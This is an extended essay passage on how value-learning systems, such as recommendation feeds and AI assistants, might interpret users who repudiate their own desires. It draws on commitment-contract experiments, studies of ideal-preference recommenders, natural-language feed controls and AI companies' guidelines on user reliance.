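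A value can be someone's own even if she learned it from her community. Most people acquire their convictions from others. Someone raised as a vegetarian may crave meat and be ashamed of the craving, and she might never have objected to meat if she had grown up in a different household. She can still have good reasons for her objection, or hold it as one of the commitments that matter most to her. When a user's repudiation comes from her community, a value learner has reason to check whether the conviction is her own, particularly if the community punished dissent, but it may find that it is.

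The task force tried to respect this difference. It accepted that some people choose to live by religious values that conflict with their attractions, and it endorsed the principle that psychologists should not rule on theology. It added that living by one's values is unlikely to make a person well if those values rest on stigma and shame. The same sermons often instill both conviction and shame, and the task force gave no measure for telling them apart.

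A learner can at least ask why the user repudiates the desire. "People would be disgusted if they knew" is a reason about other people's reactions, and it might no longer apply if the user had privacy or more accepting company. "I promised my wife" would still be a reason even if nobody else disapproved. Many answers will mix the two kinds of reason, and a person who has never had to explain her conviction may state it badly.

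A designer can also apply the same scrutiny to approval. The user who says she loves her nightly videos has friends who watch them too, and the feed's owner profits when she watches. If the designer accepts her contentment as her own without any test of privacy, company or information, but requires her neighbour's religious objection to pass all three, the designer has favoured one side before collecting any evidence. Spitzer made a similar point about his own profession in 1981, arguing that its dispute over the diagnosis was fundamentally a value judgment about heterosexuality.

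## Experiments in which people pay to restrain themselves

People who hold the noise view discount the woman's statement that she wishes she didn't want her videos, partly because she gives up nothing by saying it. Some people go further and restrain themselves, by putting up money that they will lose if they give in or by locking themselves out of an app. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment contract if it restricts or penalises a person's own later choices and offers her no financial gain. Many economists treat demand for these contracts as proof that a person sincerely wants to act differently.

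### Why a contented person would refuse a lock

Suppose the woman could buy a lock that closes the video app at ten o'clock. If she is happy to decide tonight whether to watch, the lock can't help her, because either she wouldn't have watched anyway or it would stop her from doing something she had good reason to choose. She would therefore pay for the lock only if she expected to make a choice tonight that she now wants to prevent.

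Economists usually explain such a conflict by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard model, a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a number *β* below 1. Suppose the woman's *β* is 0.5, and an evening of videos gives her 5 units of pleasure and 8 units of discomfort from tiredness the next day. At ten o'clock the tiredness counts for only 0.5 × 8 = 4, so she watches. That morning, both were in the future, so the pleasure counted for 2.5 and the tiredness for 4, and she wanted not to watch. A lock would then have been worth up to 1.5 units to her.

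A woman who buys the lock has a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense, because she doesn't want her desire to watch videos to determine what she does tonight. She may still be glad to have that desire. Even if nobody ever bought a lock by mistake, we couldn't tell from sales whether a buyer despises her taste for videos or enjoys them and needs more sleep.

She must also be aware of her bias. If she wrongly believed that her *β* was 1, she would expect to stop without help and see no reason to buy anything.

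### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether the people who take commitment contracts are the ones who want to change. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a series of choices. In one, a member could have $80 outright, or $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment can never be worth more than the outright one, so on the usual argument only someone who wanted to push herself to go would choose the conditional payment.

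The researchers also offered $80 on the condition that a member went *fewer* than 12 times, and repeated both offers with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. One randomly selected choice determined what each member received, so she had a reason to take every choice seriously.

| Number of visits | Took the contract to go at least this often | Took the contract to go less often | Took the "less" contract, among those who took the "more" contract |
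|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A few members may really have wanted to exercise less, but nobody can sensibly want to commit both to at least 12 visits and to fewer than 12. If the contracts reflected what people wanted from their future selves, those who took one should have been less likely than others to take its opposite. Instead, they were more likely to take it (43% versus 31% for the 12-visit contracts).

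Carrera and colleagues attribute this to noisy valuation. People struggle to work out what a conditional payment is worth, so some overestimate it and others underestimate it. When people can only accept or refuse, these errors don't cancel out. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10% of the time, about 14% take it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and two-thirds of them don't want it. The people who make the largest errors are the most likely to take both contracts. Others may like saying yes, or assume that a researcher wouldn't offer them something worthless.

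Careless reading is a less likely explanation. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check. Members who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet a "more" target and less likely to meet a "fewer" one. This was true even of those who had taken both contracts, so they understood the difference. Members who expected to exceed the limit in a "fewer" contract by two or even four visits took it nearly as often as everyone else, so these contracts did not appeal mainly to people who rarely went anyway.

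The contracts increased gym visits even among members who had not wanted them. In the last round of the experiment, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract at random, whether or not they had chosen it over an unconditional $80. It added 3.51 visits for members who had chosen it and 4.04 for those who had not. The prospect of losing $80 motivated both groups, so the success of a commitment is not evidence that the person wanted it.

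However, members were not content with their habits. The researchers also asked how much they would pay for an ordinary reward of a few dollars per visit. Someone who is content with her future choices should value such a reward at about what she expects to earn from it. With a reward of $1 per visit, members expected to earn $12.92 but valued the reward at $18.30, apparently because they wanted the encouragement as well as the money. Carrera and colleagues suspect that social pressure inflated the $18.30 figure. They use the larger rewards to estimate that members would pay an average of $1.78 for each extra visit they made in the future.

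Errors in this measure can go in either direction, so they cancel out in the average of a large group but not in one person's estimate. About a third of the individual estimates were negative, which, taken literally, would mean that the person wanted to exercise less. A gym could use the average to decide whether to offer rewards, but the woman's feed has to be based on what she herself wants, and one answer from her would be a poor guide to that. The measure was also only weakly related to who took the contracts.

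### Why self-knowledge reduced demand

Without any reward, members expected to make an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks, but they made 7.2. In the later rounds, the researchers showed some members a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This information reduced take-up of the contracts by about 8 percentage points, though it should have increased take-up if people take contracts because they know they lack self-control. It also increased the amount members would pay to change their behaviour.

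Both effects make sense. Suppose a member thinks she has a 90% chance of making 12 visits under the contract. Her expected loss is $8, and she may think the extra motivation is worth that. If she learns that her chance is closer to 60%, her expected loss rises to $32. She now understands better why she needs help, but also knows that this kind of help is likely to cost her too much.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that, compared with taking the $80 outright, members lost an average of $7.91 on the 8-visit contract, $18.69 on the 12-visit contract and $10.51 on the 16-visit contract. A rough calculation for 12 visits shows how people can exercise more and still be worse off. The researchers estimate that members valued the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66, and that their average *β* was 0.55, though members seemed to believe it was 0.84. A member with these values goes to the gym unprompted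 whenever the effort costs her less than 0.55 × 9.66, or $5.31. Any extra visit therefore costs her at least $5.31 in effort and leaves her at most $4.35 better off, so 3.51 extra visits are worth at most about $15. But 35% of those who took the contract missed the target and lost the $80. That averages $28 across everyone who took it, so the average net loss is at least about $13.

The loss is larger in the full model, which allows for differences between members. But if the forfeited money is counted as a gain to whoever receives it, the contracts did slightly more good than harm. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance by the same amount and done more good.

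The researchers caution that taking a contract may still reveal something about a person, even if it is a poor measure by itself. They also note that they tested one type of contract at one gym, that people might think harder when more money is at stake, and that they did not test how uncertainty about the coming weeks affects demand for contracts. Their estimates of losses also treat a person's patient preferences as her true interests, an assumption other economists dispute. Evans and colleagues made a similar assumption when they inferred what people wanted from where they ate lunch.

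### Commitments that people renew

People make fewer mistakes about a contract once they have experience with it. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) describes a 13-month experiment with data-entry workers in India, who earned a fixed amount for each item they entered correctly. On randomly chosen days, a worker could set herself a target. She earned her usual pay if she reached it and half that if she missed it. Workers set targets 36% of the time.

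Workers produced 8% more on payday than at the start of the weekly pay cycle, presumably because the reward for their effort was closer. This is a separate sign of present bias, and someone with a strong bias should show a larger rise.

At first, workers with large and small payday effects set targets about equally often, as one would expect if many of them were just trying out the contract. After two months, workers with large payday effects were 20.6 percentage points (73%) more likely to set a target than those with small effects. Workers with small effects set targets less often than they had at first, and those who missed a target became 12 percentage points less likely to set another. Having the option to set a target raised output by 9% among workers with large payday effects and had no detectable effect on the others.

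The theory predicts that present bias will make workers keener to commit themselves the evening before work than that morning, but overall they were not. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers were waiting to find out whether their train was late or the office network slow. Their evidence is that people whose work depended less on such things did commit more in the evening.

The woman's feed could learn from renewals in the same way. She may just be curious the first time she switches on a lock, but if she renews it after finding the app closed on fifty nights, she knows what she is giving up.

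### Commitments at a sure loss

A gym member who is certain of making 12 visits can take the contract at no cost, but people are less willing to accept restrictions that could cost them money. Carrera and colleagues describe one experiment in which demand for restrictions fell substantially when the researchers charged a small fee. Across the studies they reviewed, an average of 47% of people accepted a possible penalty when they risked the researchers' money, but only 22% did when they risked their own.

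In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who reported averaging at least three standard drinks a day. For three weeks, they visited an office every day and took a breath test. Each week, some of them chose between a fixed payment and one that depended on arriving sober. More than half chose the sobriety payment when it could at best equal the fixed one. More than a third still chose it when the fixed payment was higher than the most they could earn by staying sober, which meant giving up about 10% of their daily income even if they arrived sober every time.

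A driver could have chosen this by mistake only by overlooking a guaranteed loss. Some drivers may have overlooked it, or may have wanted to please the staff. Schilbach did not test how many drivers would accept whatever he suggested, which he could have done by offering to pay them for arriving drunk. Still, the drivers' choices are stronger evidence of a real wish to restrain themselves than the gym contracts are.

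However, the wish was limited. Schilbach's randomly assigned sobriety payments raised the share of drivers who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but the men drank almost as much overall because they drank later in the day. Their savings at the office rose by more than half. A learner that observed only the contract might infer that a driver wanted to give up alcohol, and might therefore stop showing him bars. But his choice supports only the conclusion that he didn't want to be drunk during the day.

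### Limits on phone use

The experiment closest to the woman's situation is in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). Roughly 2,000 American adults took part in 2020, and the experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. When participants could set limits on their own future screen time, their use fell substantially. The experiment also paid people for a time to use social media less, and their use remained lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

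The limits are consistent with what people say. According to Allcott and colleagues' 2026 policy brief, many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. In this case, a feed that gave no weight to their complaints would ignore both what they say and what they do when they can limit their use.

The researchers estimate with a model that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. If that average applied to the woman, they would account for about 37 minutes of her two hours, and she would watch the other 83 minutes even if she had all the self-control she wanted. A feed that responded to her limit by removing all the videos would do much more than she had asked for. But the 31% depends on the model, and her share could be much higher or lower.

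Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the woman might set a looser limit than she would if she could predict her evenings accurately.

### Commitments that fail

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes an experiment by Giné, Karlan and Zinman with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could put money into a savings account and would lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, and 66% of those failed the test, but offering the account still raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points. About 4 in every 100 people offered the account took it and passed. If the account affected only those who took it, most of those who passed would not have quit without it.

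The other 89% were not necessarily content to smoke. Some may have had no money to spare, and others may have expected to fail the test. A learner would therefore be wrong to treat every refusal as approval of the habit.

John ran another experiment in the Philippines, with 913 people on low incomes. Half of them were offered an account that required regular deposits, and those who opened one chose their own penalty for missing deposits. Of those offered the account, 27% opened it, and 55% of these later defaulted, typically losing about a day's wages. More than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account. One possible explanation, John suggests, is that people chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

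The woman's case shows how this could happen. Suppose she chooses a penalty that she must pay the next day if she watches, and she thinks her *β* is 0.6 when it is really 0.5. She expects a penalty of 1 to be enough to stop her, because tomorrow's tiredness and the penalty will count for 0.6 × (8 + 1) = 5.4, more than the 5 she gets from watching. But at ten o'clock they count for only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so she watches the videos and pays the penalty as well. The penalty needed to be more than 2 to stop her.

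John found that people who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account. Those who did open it chose larger penalties and defaulted less. This fits the gym experiment, in which information about past attendance made the contracts less popular. Demand for a weak contract may come mostly from people who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it.

Misjudging what it takes to keep a commitment is different from noisy valuation. If a gym member accepts a contract because she has misjudged its worth, her choice is weak evidence that she wants to exercise more. A man who opens an account to save for school fees and never makes a second deposit may have sincerely wanted to save. He was wrong about what saving would take, and he lost money on the contract, but neither fact casts doubt on his wish. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would probably lose his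 deposit too, even though he sincerely wants to quit.

People may also restrict themselves for reasons that have nothing to do with their own desires. John considers persuasion by the accounts' marketers and conflict within households. For example, someone might lock up her savings to keep them from her husband, even though she has no trouble saving by herself.

Failure is common even when people design their own contracts. *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) recruited 1,629 members of a gym chain in Stockholm and let some of them write a contract with a target of their choice. Part of this group was also invited to add their own money, which would go to charity if they missed the target, and 41% did. Offering this option raised visits by 21% compared with offering no contract. Offering a contract without money raised them by 8%, though that increase could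 be due to chance. Only about 20% of those invited to add money met their targets.

People who rated their self-control as poor were more likely to add money in Stockholm, but a standard test of present bias did not predict who would. A person's own account of her weaknesses may therefore be a better guide to why she commits herself than a test based on hypothetical payments.

### Committing in front of other people

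In 2017, Christine Exley and Jeffrey Naecker published "Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices". As the title indicates, people are more willing to commit themselves when others can see them do it. Carrera and colleagues list the paper's take-up rates as 41% to 65%.

Even people who pay to restrain themselves may therefore be trying to impress someone. If the woman's sister is in the room, looking disciplined may be worth the $5 she pays for a lock. A platform could estimate how much this matters by randomly offering the lock to some users in private and to others where their friends will see, as survey researchers do with sensitive questions. For an individual user, the safest course is to let her commit in private and tell nobody.

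### What paying adds to a spoken repudiation

Taking a lock can be weaker evidence than a spoken repudiation, because some people accept any contract offered to them. The earlier calculation compared two hypotheses, that the woman would be better off without her videos (H1) and that she values them and feels guilty (H2). Suppose that 30% of women accept any contract under either hypothesis, and that among the rest, 30% take the lock under H1 and 5% under H2. These numbers are invented, but they include the kind of error found at the gym. The probability of taking the lock is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 under H1 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 under H2. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for H1, seeing her take the lock raises it to 0.60, compared with 0.73 after one spoken repudiation in the original example.

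The feed could then offer her the opposite contract, under which she would lose money if she watched for less than two hours. Suppose only women who accept any contract would take it. The probability of H1 rises to 0.86 if she refuses and falls back to 0.5 if she accepts, because accepting both shows only that she accepts contracts. In practice the check would be less effective, since people who make errors don't accept every offer. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that members who took a "more" contract and refused the matching "less" one valued changing their behaviour more than others did.

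A learner should give more weight to a lock if the woman looked for it herself, paid with her own money, told nobody, and renewed it after being locked out of the app for two months. It would be hard to do all of that by mistake or for show. But she could still do it out of lasting guilt. The man who told a learner in 1980 that he wished he were not attracted to men might have paid a therapist for years. Emily, the chemistry student, might have agreed to forfeit her savings if she ever left her programme. This would have shown that they were sincere, but not that they were right to reject the desire.

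The payment could also matter for Bratman, who thinks a repudiation gets its authority from a policy. A woman who locks the app every night for a year seems to have such a policy. A single purchase at a weak moment doesn't amount to one, and neither does forgetting to cancel the lock.

Even when a learner has good reason to trust a commitment, it should do only what the commitment covers. If the woman has locked the app from ten o'clock, the feed has her permission to stop showing her clips after ten, but she has not asked it to hide them at lunchtime or to change her taste for them. If she never buys a lock, she may be content with her evenings, but she may also expect to stop tomorrow without one, or may have already found a way around three locks.

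## Feeds and assistants that follow what users wish they wanted

A lock stops the woman from watching after ten o'clock, but it doesn't affect what the feed offers her before then. A feed could instead learn what she wishes she wanted and recommend that. Researchers have built such a recommender for news articles and compared it with one that recommends what people are drawn to.

### Actual and ideal preferences

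Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained two sets of models on these data. Both used a person's "now" and "later" answers about 42 of the posts to make predictions about the other ten articles. One set predicted how much the person would actually want to read each article, and the other predicted how much they would ideally want to.

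In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered the questions about the 42 posts. Each was then randomly assigned to receive the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or one picked at random from the ten. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than the random one on every measure.

The two sets of models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom they differed. If the three groups were about equal in size, that is a little under 60% of those who received a personalised recommendation. For these people, the "ideal" models were more likely to recommend articles such as tips on personal finance, and the "actual" models articles such as a story about a paternity scandal.

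| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Before reading: the recommendation would make me better off (out of 7) | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| After reading: the article made me better off (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
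| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Participants were told that if they turned down the recommendation, they would get a random article from the ten. Of those offered their predicted ideal article, 60% preferred the random choice. Everyone then had to read the recommended article regardless, so the later ratings include those from people who had turned it down.

Khambatta and colleagues conclude that users and companies would both benefit if algorithms learned what each person was striving for. A hedonist could conclude from the same table that the recommender should offer the scandal, because people enjoyed it more.

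The experiment also made the choice between the two recommenders fairly easy. The researchers had selected the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed a lot. In the training data, the "ideal" pick scored about 15 points higher than the "actual" pick on ideal ratings, but only about 4 points lower on actual ones. Readers therefore gave up little of what they wanted, whereas an unwilling addict who took a walk instead of the drug would give up much more.

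An ideal rating is also weaker than a repudiation. The "actual" pick had an average ideal rating of 50, the middle of the scale, so people on the whole didn't wish to be rid of their interest in it, though they would ideally have read something else. The woman could rate a documentary 65 and a clip of a dog on a skateboard 50 without objecting to her taste for the clip. Ratings varied widely, so some participants probably did reject what drew them, but the results don't separate them from the others.

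### Whether the readers were better off

The paper's title claims that users were better off, but the evidence is their own reports. The beliefs behind a user's ideal rating could also lead her to report a benefit later. Someone who thinks responsible adults read about pensions may say that she would ideally read the finance tips, and later that they did her good, even if she forgot them within hours. Her second answer would then only repeat the first, just as the woman's fifth complaint about her videos may only express the same guilt as her first.

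The scores are compatible with this. Before reading, people who received the ideal article expected more benefit than those who received the actual one, by 0.69 points. After reading, the difference was 0.71, so reading barely changed it. We would see this if people were good at predicting which articles would help them, or if they had decided in advance which kind is worthwhile.

Participants said they enjoyed the ideal articles less, though, so they weren't praising them indiscriminately. A better test would measure something that depends less on the reader's opinion of the article, such as whether she had saved any money a month later. For the woman with the videos, it might measure how long she slept.

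Outside the experiment, people skip articles they don't want to read. If a score of 1 means that an article did no good, reading an actual-preference article was worth 2.20 points on average and reading an ideal-preference one was worth 2.91. People would choose to read 52 of every 100 actual-preference recommendations and 40 of every 100 ideal-preference ones. If those who chose to read benefited as much as the average participant, the total benefit would be 52 × 2.20 = 114 points for actual-preference recommendations and 40 × 2.91 = 116 for ideal-preference ones, so almost all of the ideal recommender's advantage would disappear.

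This rough calculation leaves out what people do after skipping an article. If the woman skips a documentary, puts down her phone and goes to sleep, the feed has served her better than if she had watched it. Fewer clicks could be the main benefit for her, though they would look like a failure in the platform's data.

Having people read one article can't show whether a user would tire of documentaries or come to like them after forty evenings. There is slight evidence that she might come to like them. Among participants who had not chosen the recommended article but had to read it anyway, those with an ideal-preference article were slightly more inclined to read similar ones in future. Khambatta and colleagues had not predicted this, and the difference between these participants and those who chose to read was barely statistically significant. These participants were also required to read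 the article, whereas a real feed can't require anyone to finish a documentary.

### Side effects of following stated preferences

Political posts are a harder case, because what people say they want to see can affect others as well as themselves. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report a study of 806 Twitter users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each of these.

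Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it selected were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was succeeding when judged by users' behavior.

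Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and its tweets left readers happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

Nobody scrolled through this third feed, and the researchers built it from only about 20 tweets per person. Half of these came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets by political opponents to include. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who expects reflection to filter out bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a feed that followed people's considered answers would preserve that bias while removing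 the outrage they regret clicking on.

When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers could also put the less hostile ones first. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. But the designers had added this goal themselves, so the feed no longer followed only the users' answers.

Some kinds of behaviour seem to fit people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others. The accounts these users followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those accounts' posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

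Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Epstein and colleagues note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suggest that this could create a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They haven't shown that this happens, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people.

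A value learner can therefore trust some kinds of behaviour more than others. When the woman sends a clip to her sister, she gives better evidence that she values it than when she watches it to the end, and an observation model can weight the two acts differently.

### Paying for a better algorithm

Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study said they would pay 35 cents a month more for the ideal recommender, but nobody charged them, and they gave the figure before reading the article. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) used real money to test whether people can tell which of two algorithms serves them better.

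The 284 people in his analysis chose from ranked lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much each participant should value them, given the attitude to risk he had measured at the start. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform less to pay out. Participants knew the algorithms only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2, and used each for ten rounds. With the algorithm that also considered the platform's costs, they chose lotteries worth an average of $0.57 less to them.

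He then gave each participant $1, which they could keep or spend on a better chance of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten rounds. They spent an average of 14 cents in favour of the better one. The amount a person spent was almost unrelated to how much the better algorithm had helped them.

Even 14 cents was more than the expected gain in prizes. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the chosen algorithm from 50% to 100%, and only one of the last ten rounds could count towards the bonus. Since the average benefit was $0.57, spending the dollar raised the expected bonus by only about 29 cents. Schleef thinks people were paying for a rough impression of which list was nicer to choose from.

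Few people wish they had different tastes in lotteries, so the experiment doesn't measure what anyone would pay for help with a repudiated desire. The woman would also have more information if her app labeled its feeds "what you usually watch" and "what you wish you watched". She might pay for the second because of its name, without noticing whether it improved her evenings. Her payment would be some evidence of what she aspires to, but poor evidence that the feed was working.

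### Feeds that take written instructions

Khambatta and colleagues' models had to predict people's ideals from their answers about other articles. With language models, users can describe their ideals in words, and designers can try to build feeds that follow them.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested this on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. They used a browser extension in which users list topics they want to see more of or avoid. The extension also suggests topics to add. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it asks whether she wants to avoid video games. It removes and inserts videos to match the listed topics, and simulates viewing so that YouTube's own algorithm adjusts too.

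Fifteen people recruited from a university took part for ten days. Eight had the full version. The other seven could also write down their preferences, but they had to remember to update them and to tell the extension to adjust the feed. Videos that participants wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time in the full-version group, compared with 20% and 21% in the other group. Those with the full version revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other seven made about one revision in total.

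Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the groups were so small, but the difference in revisions is large enough to be informative. A user who never changed an instruction she wrote on the first day might still have wanted it on the tenth, or she might have forgotten it. Prompts keep her instructions current, but they can also suggest preferences she didn't have. A woman who disliked one clip because it was boring may agree to avoid all video games only because the extension proposed it.

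The measures capture how well the feed matched what people asked for, not whether they were glad of it a month later. Participants wrote mostly about topics and seldom about compulsive use. The woman with the videos is not complaining about a topic, so her feed could perfectly follow an instruction to avoid dogs on skateboards and still keep her up for two hours with astronomy.

Simulated viewing brings the feed closer to what she asked for, but it does so by adding videos she never watched to her YouTube history. Another value learner that used this history would wrongly count them as her choices.

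A user's first description of what she wants is often incomplete. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people create custom feeds on the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred feeds based on an interview, which pointed out gaps and borderline cases, over feeds based on descriptions they had written unaided. For example, someone who asks for "no more silly videos" may miss the ones her sister makes, an exception that a few questions would have revealed before the feed filtered them out.

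Other designs make it easy to correct mistakes afterwards. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of everything a user has asked for, with controls to strengthen or weaken each request if the feed overreacts. The controls are meant partly to let people turn down content they watch out of habit. In *PILOT* (2025), a language model turns an ordinary request into proposed rules, and nothing changes until the user accepts them. She can later pause or remove a rule, or restore an earlier version of her settings.

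These features suit repudiations because some repudiations don't last. They also let the woman see what the feed is doing, so it doesn't change her tastes without her knowledge. But if she can delete a rule with one tap, whether it stays in force depends on her mood at ten o'clock. The feed could delay deletions until the next morning, but that would bind her to the rule overnight, so she would have to agree to the delay beforehand.

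A larger trial is feasible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited users of Facebook, X and Reddit to install an extension that could rearrange their feeds. More than 17,000 people installed it, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The researchers assigned the rankings at random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people write their own. A similar trial could randomly decide whose instructions the feed follows and compare sleep, regret and time online over several months. It would also have to account for people dropping out.

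### Buttons, requests and legal duties

Most platforms let users mark a post as "not interested" or ask to see less of something. According to Barua and colleagues, people seldom use these controls, partly because they can't tell whether the controls have any effect. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report about a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for "less of this" more than 100 times and still received distressing medical posts.

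All those requests may have come from one lasting anxiety, but they didn't come from a passing mood, and the user would have lost very little if the feed had hidden some medical posts. Even a designer who holds the noise view would have trouble justifying a feed that ignored the requests.

A single case can't show how often the buttons fail. To measure that, an auditor needs two accounts with the same history and has to press the button on only one of them. Without the second account, a drop in medical posts might just mean there was less medical news that week. The auditor also has to keep checking for a while, because a feed that learns mainly from what the user views can start showing the unwanted posts again.

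Several companies have begun to offer plain-language controls for their feeds. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that Meta was testing a Threads feature called Dear Algo, in which people post requests such as "less celebrity gossip". YouTube was trying a prompt where users type what they want more or less of. Elon Musk had announced that X users would be able to adjust their timelines by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot. TikTok instead has sliders for a list of topics. These descriptions don't show how closely any of the feeds follows a request.

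According to a summary by Tech and Social Cohesion, *CTRL-Rec* (2025) found that people who typed requests were more satisfied and felt more in control than people who had only menus or sliders. But people can feel in control even if their feed hasn't changed. And if friends can read what the woman posts to her algorithm, she may ask for the feed she would like them to think she wants.

Platforms have mixed incentives to follow such requests. *Bonsai* (2025), which builds feeds from users' written intentions, cites experiments that Meta ran in 2020 with feeds closer to chronological order. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A company that sells advertising would probably see this as a loss, even if many users were relieved. But Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can make people more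 likely to stay with a service. Many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", though they still give engagement much more weight.

The law also gives users some control. As Tech and Social Cohesion explains, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, explain how their recommendations work, and give people accessible ways to modify them. A Dutch court required Meta to make the feed without profiling easy to find and to stop switching users back to the other one. The second requirement is important for repudiations because if the woman changes her feed at breakfast and the app changes it back by evening, her calm decision has no effect in the evening, when she meant it to apply.

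A feed without profiling still doesn't follow her second-order desires. It no longer uses her two hours of viewing to choose what she sees, but it can't use her wish for something better either. If she follows forty accounts that post short clips, a chronological feed will be full of short clips.

The Better Feeds Model Bill, a proposal from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, goes further. It would require platforms to let users "expressly and unambiguously communicate their preferences" and to take all reasonable steps to follow them. "Fewer short videos after ten" would meet that standard, but "I wish I didn't want this" probably would not, because it doesn't specify what the feed should do. A platform could comply with such a law and still disregard most of the ways people actually repudiate their desires, unless it asked users what they meant.

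### What AI companies tell their assistants

A chatbot can ask such questions more easily than a feed can. Using it can also become a habit that the user regrets, for example if she finds she no longer writes difficult emails without it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. Under the constitution, people can rely on Claude for some tasks, but it matters whether they would endorse this on reflection. Claude can simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, while someone who does want to learn needs a different kind of help. It also matters whether Claude can reasonably infer that a form of dependence is against the person's long-term interest. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping the person find other sources of support.

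This test is closer to the evidence view than to the decisive view. What a person would endorse on reflection matters a great deal, but so does a judgment about her interests that she may not share. Because the test is about what she *would* endorse, it is also closer to Railton's informed adviser than to a test based on what she has said. If she tells Claude she wishes she didn't need it for every email, that is good evidence of what she would endorse. Most users never say anything like this, so Claude has to guess.

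In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under this section, models should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Taken by itself, this instruction applies equally to a man who is happy to confide only in ChatGPT and a man who wishes he could stop. A test based on which desires users endorse on reflection could treat the two men differently.

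Both documents state what the companies intend, but their assistants may behave differently. Ellis and Huang measured how readily Claude and GPT follow written instructions, but only about lotteries. Their experiment doesn't show whether either assistant would help a person rely on it less if she said she wanted to.

Researchers could test this with people who say they depend on a chatbot too much. They could randomly assign these people to assistants with different instructions about reliance, then some months later measure how much they use the assistant and ask whether they are glad of the change. The researchers would need to ask outside the chatbot, because people may give an assistant excellent ratings at the end of each conversation even if they can't stop using it.

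## Self-exclusion and advance directives: paternalism in both directions

If the woman's feed waits until morning before deleting one of her rules, it holds her to what she wanted earlier in the day. Gambling regulators and psychiatrists already use similar arrangements with much higher stakes. A British gambler can block herself from every licensed gambling website for five years. A Dutch patient with bipolar disorder can instruct her doctors to treat her the next time she refuses treatment.

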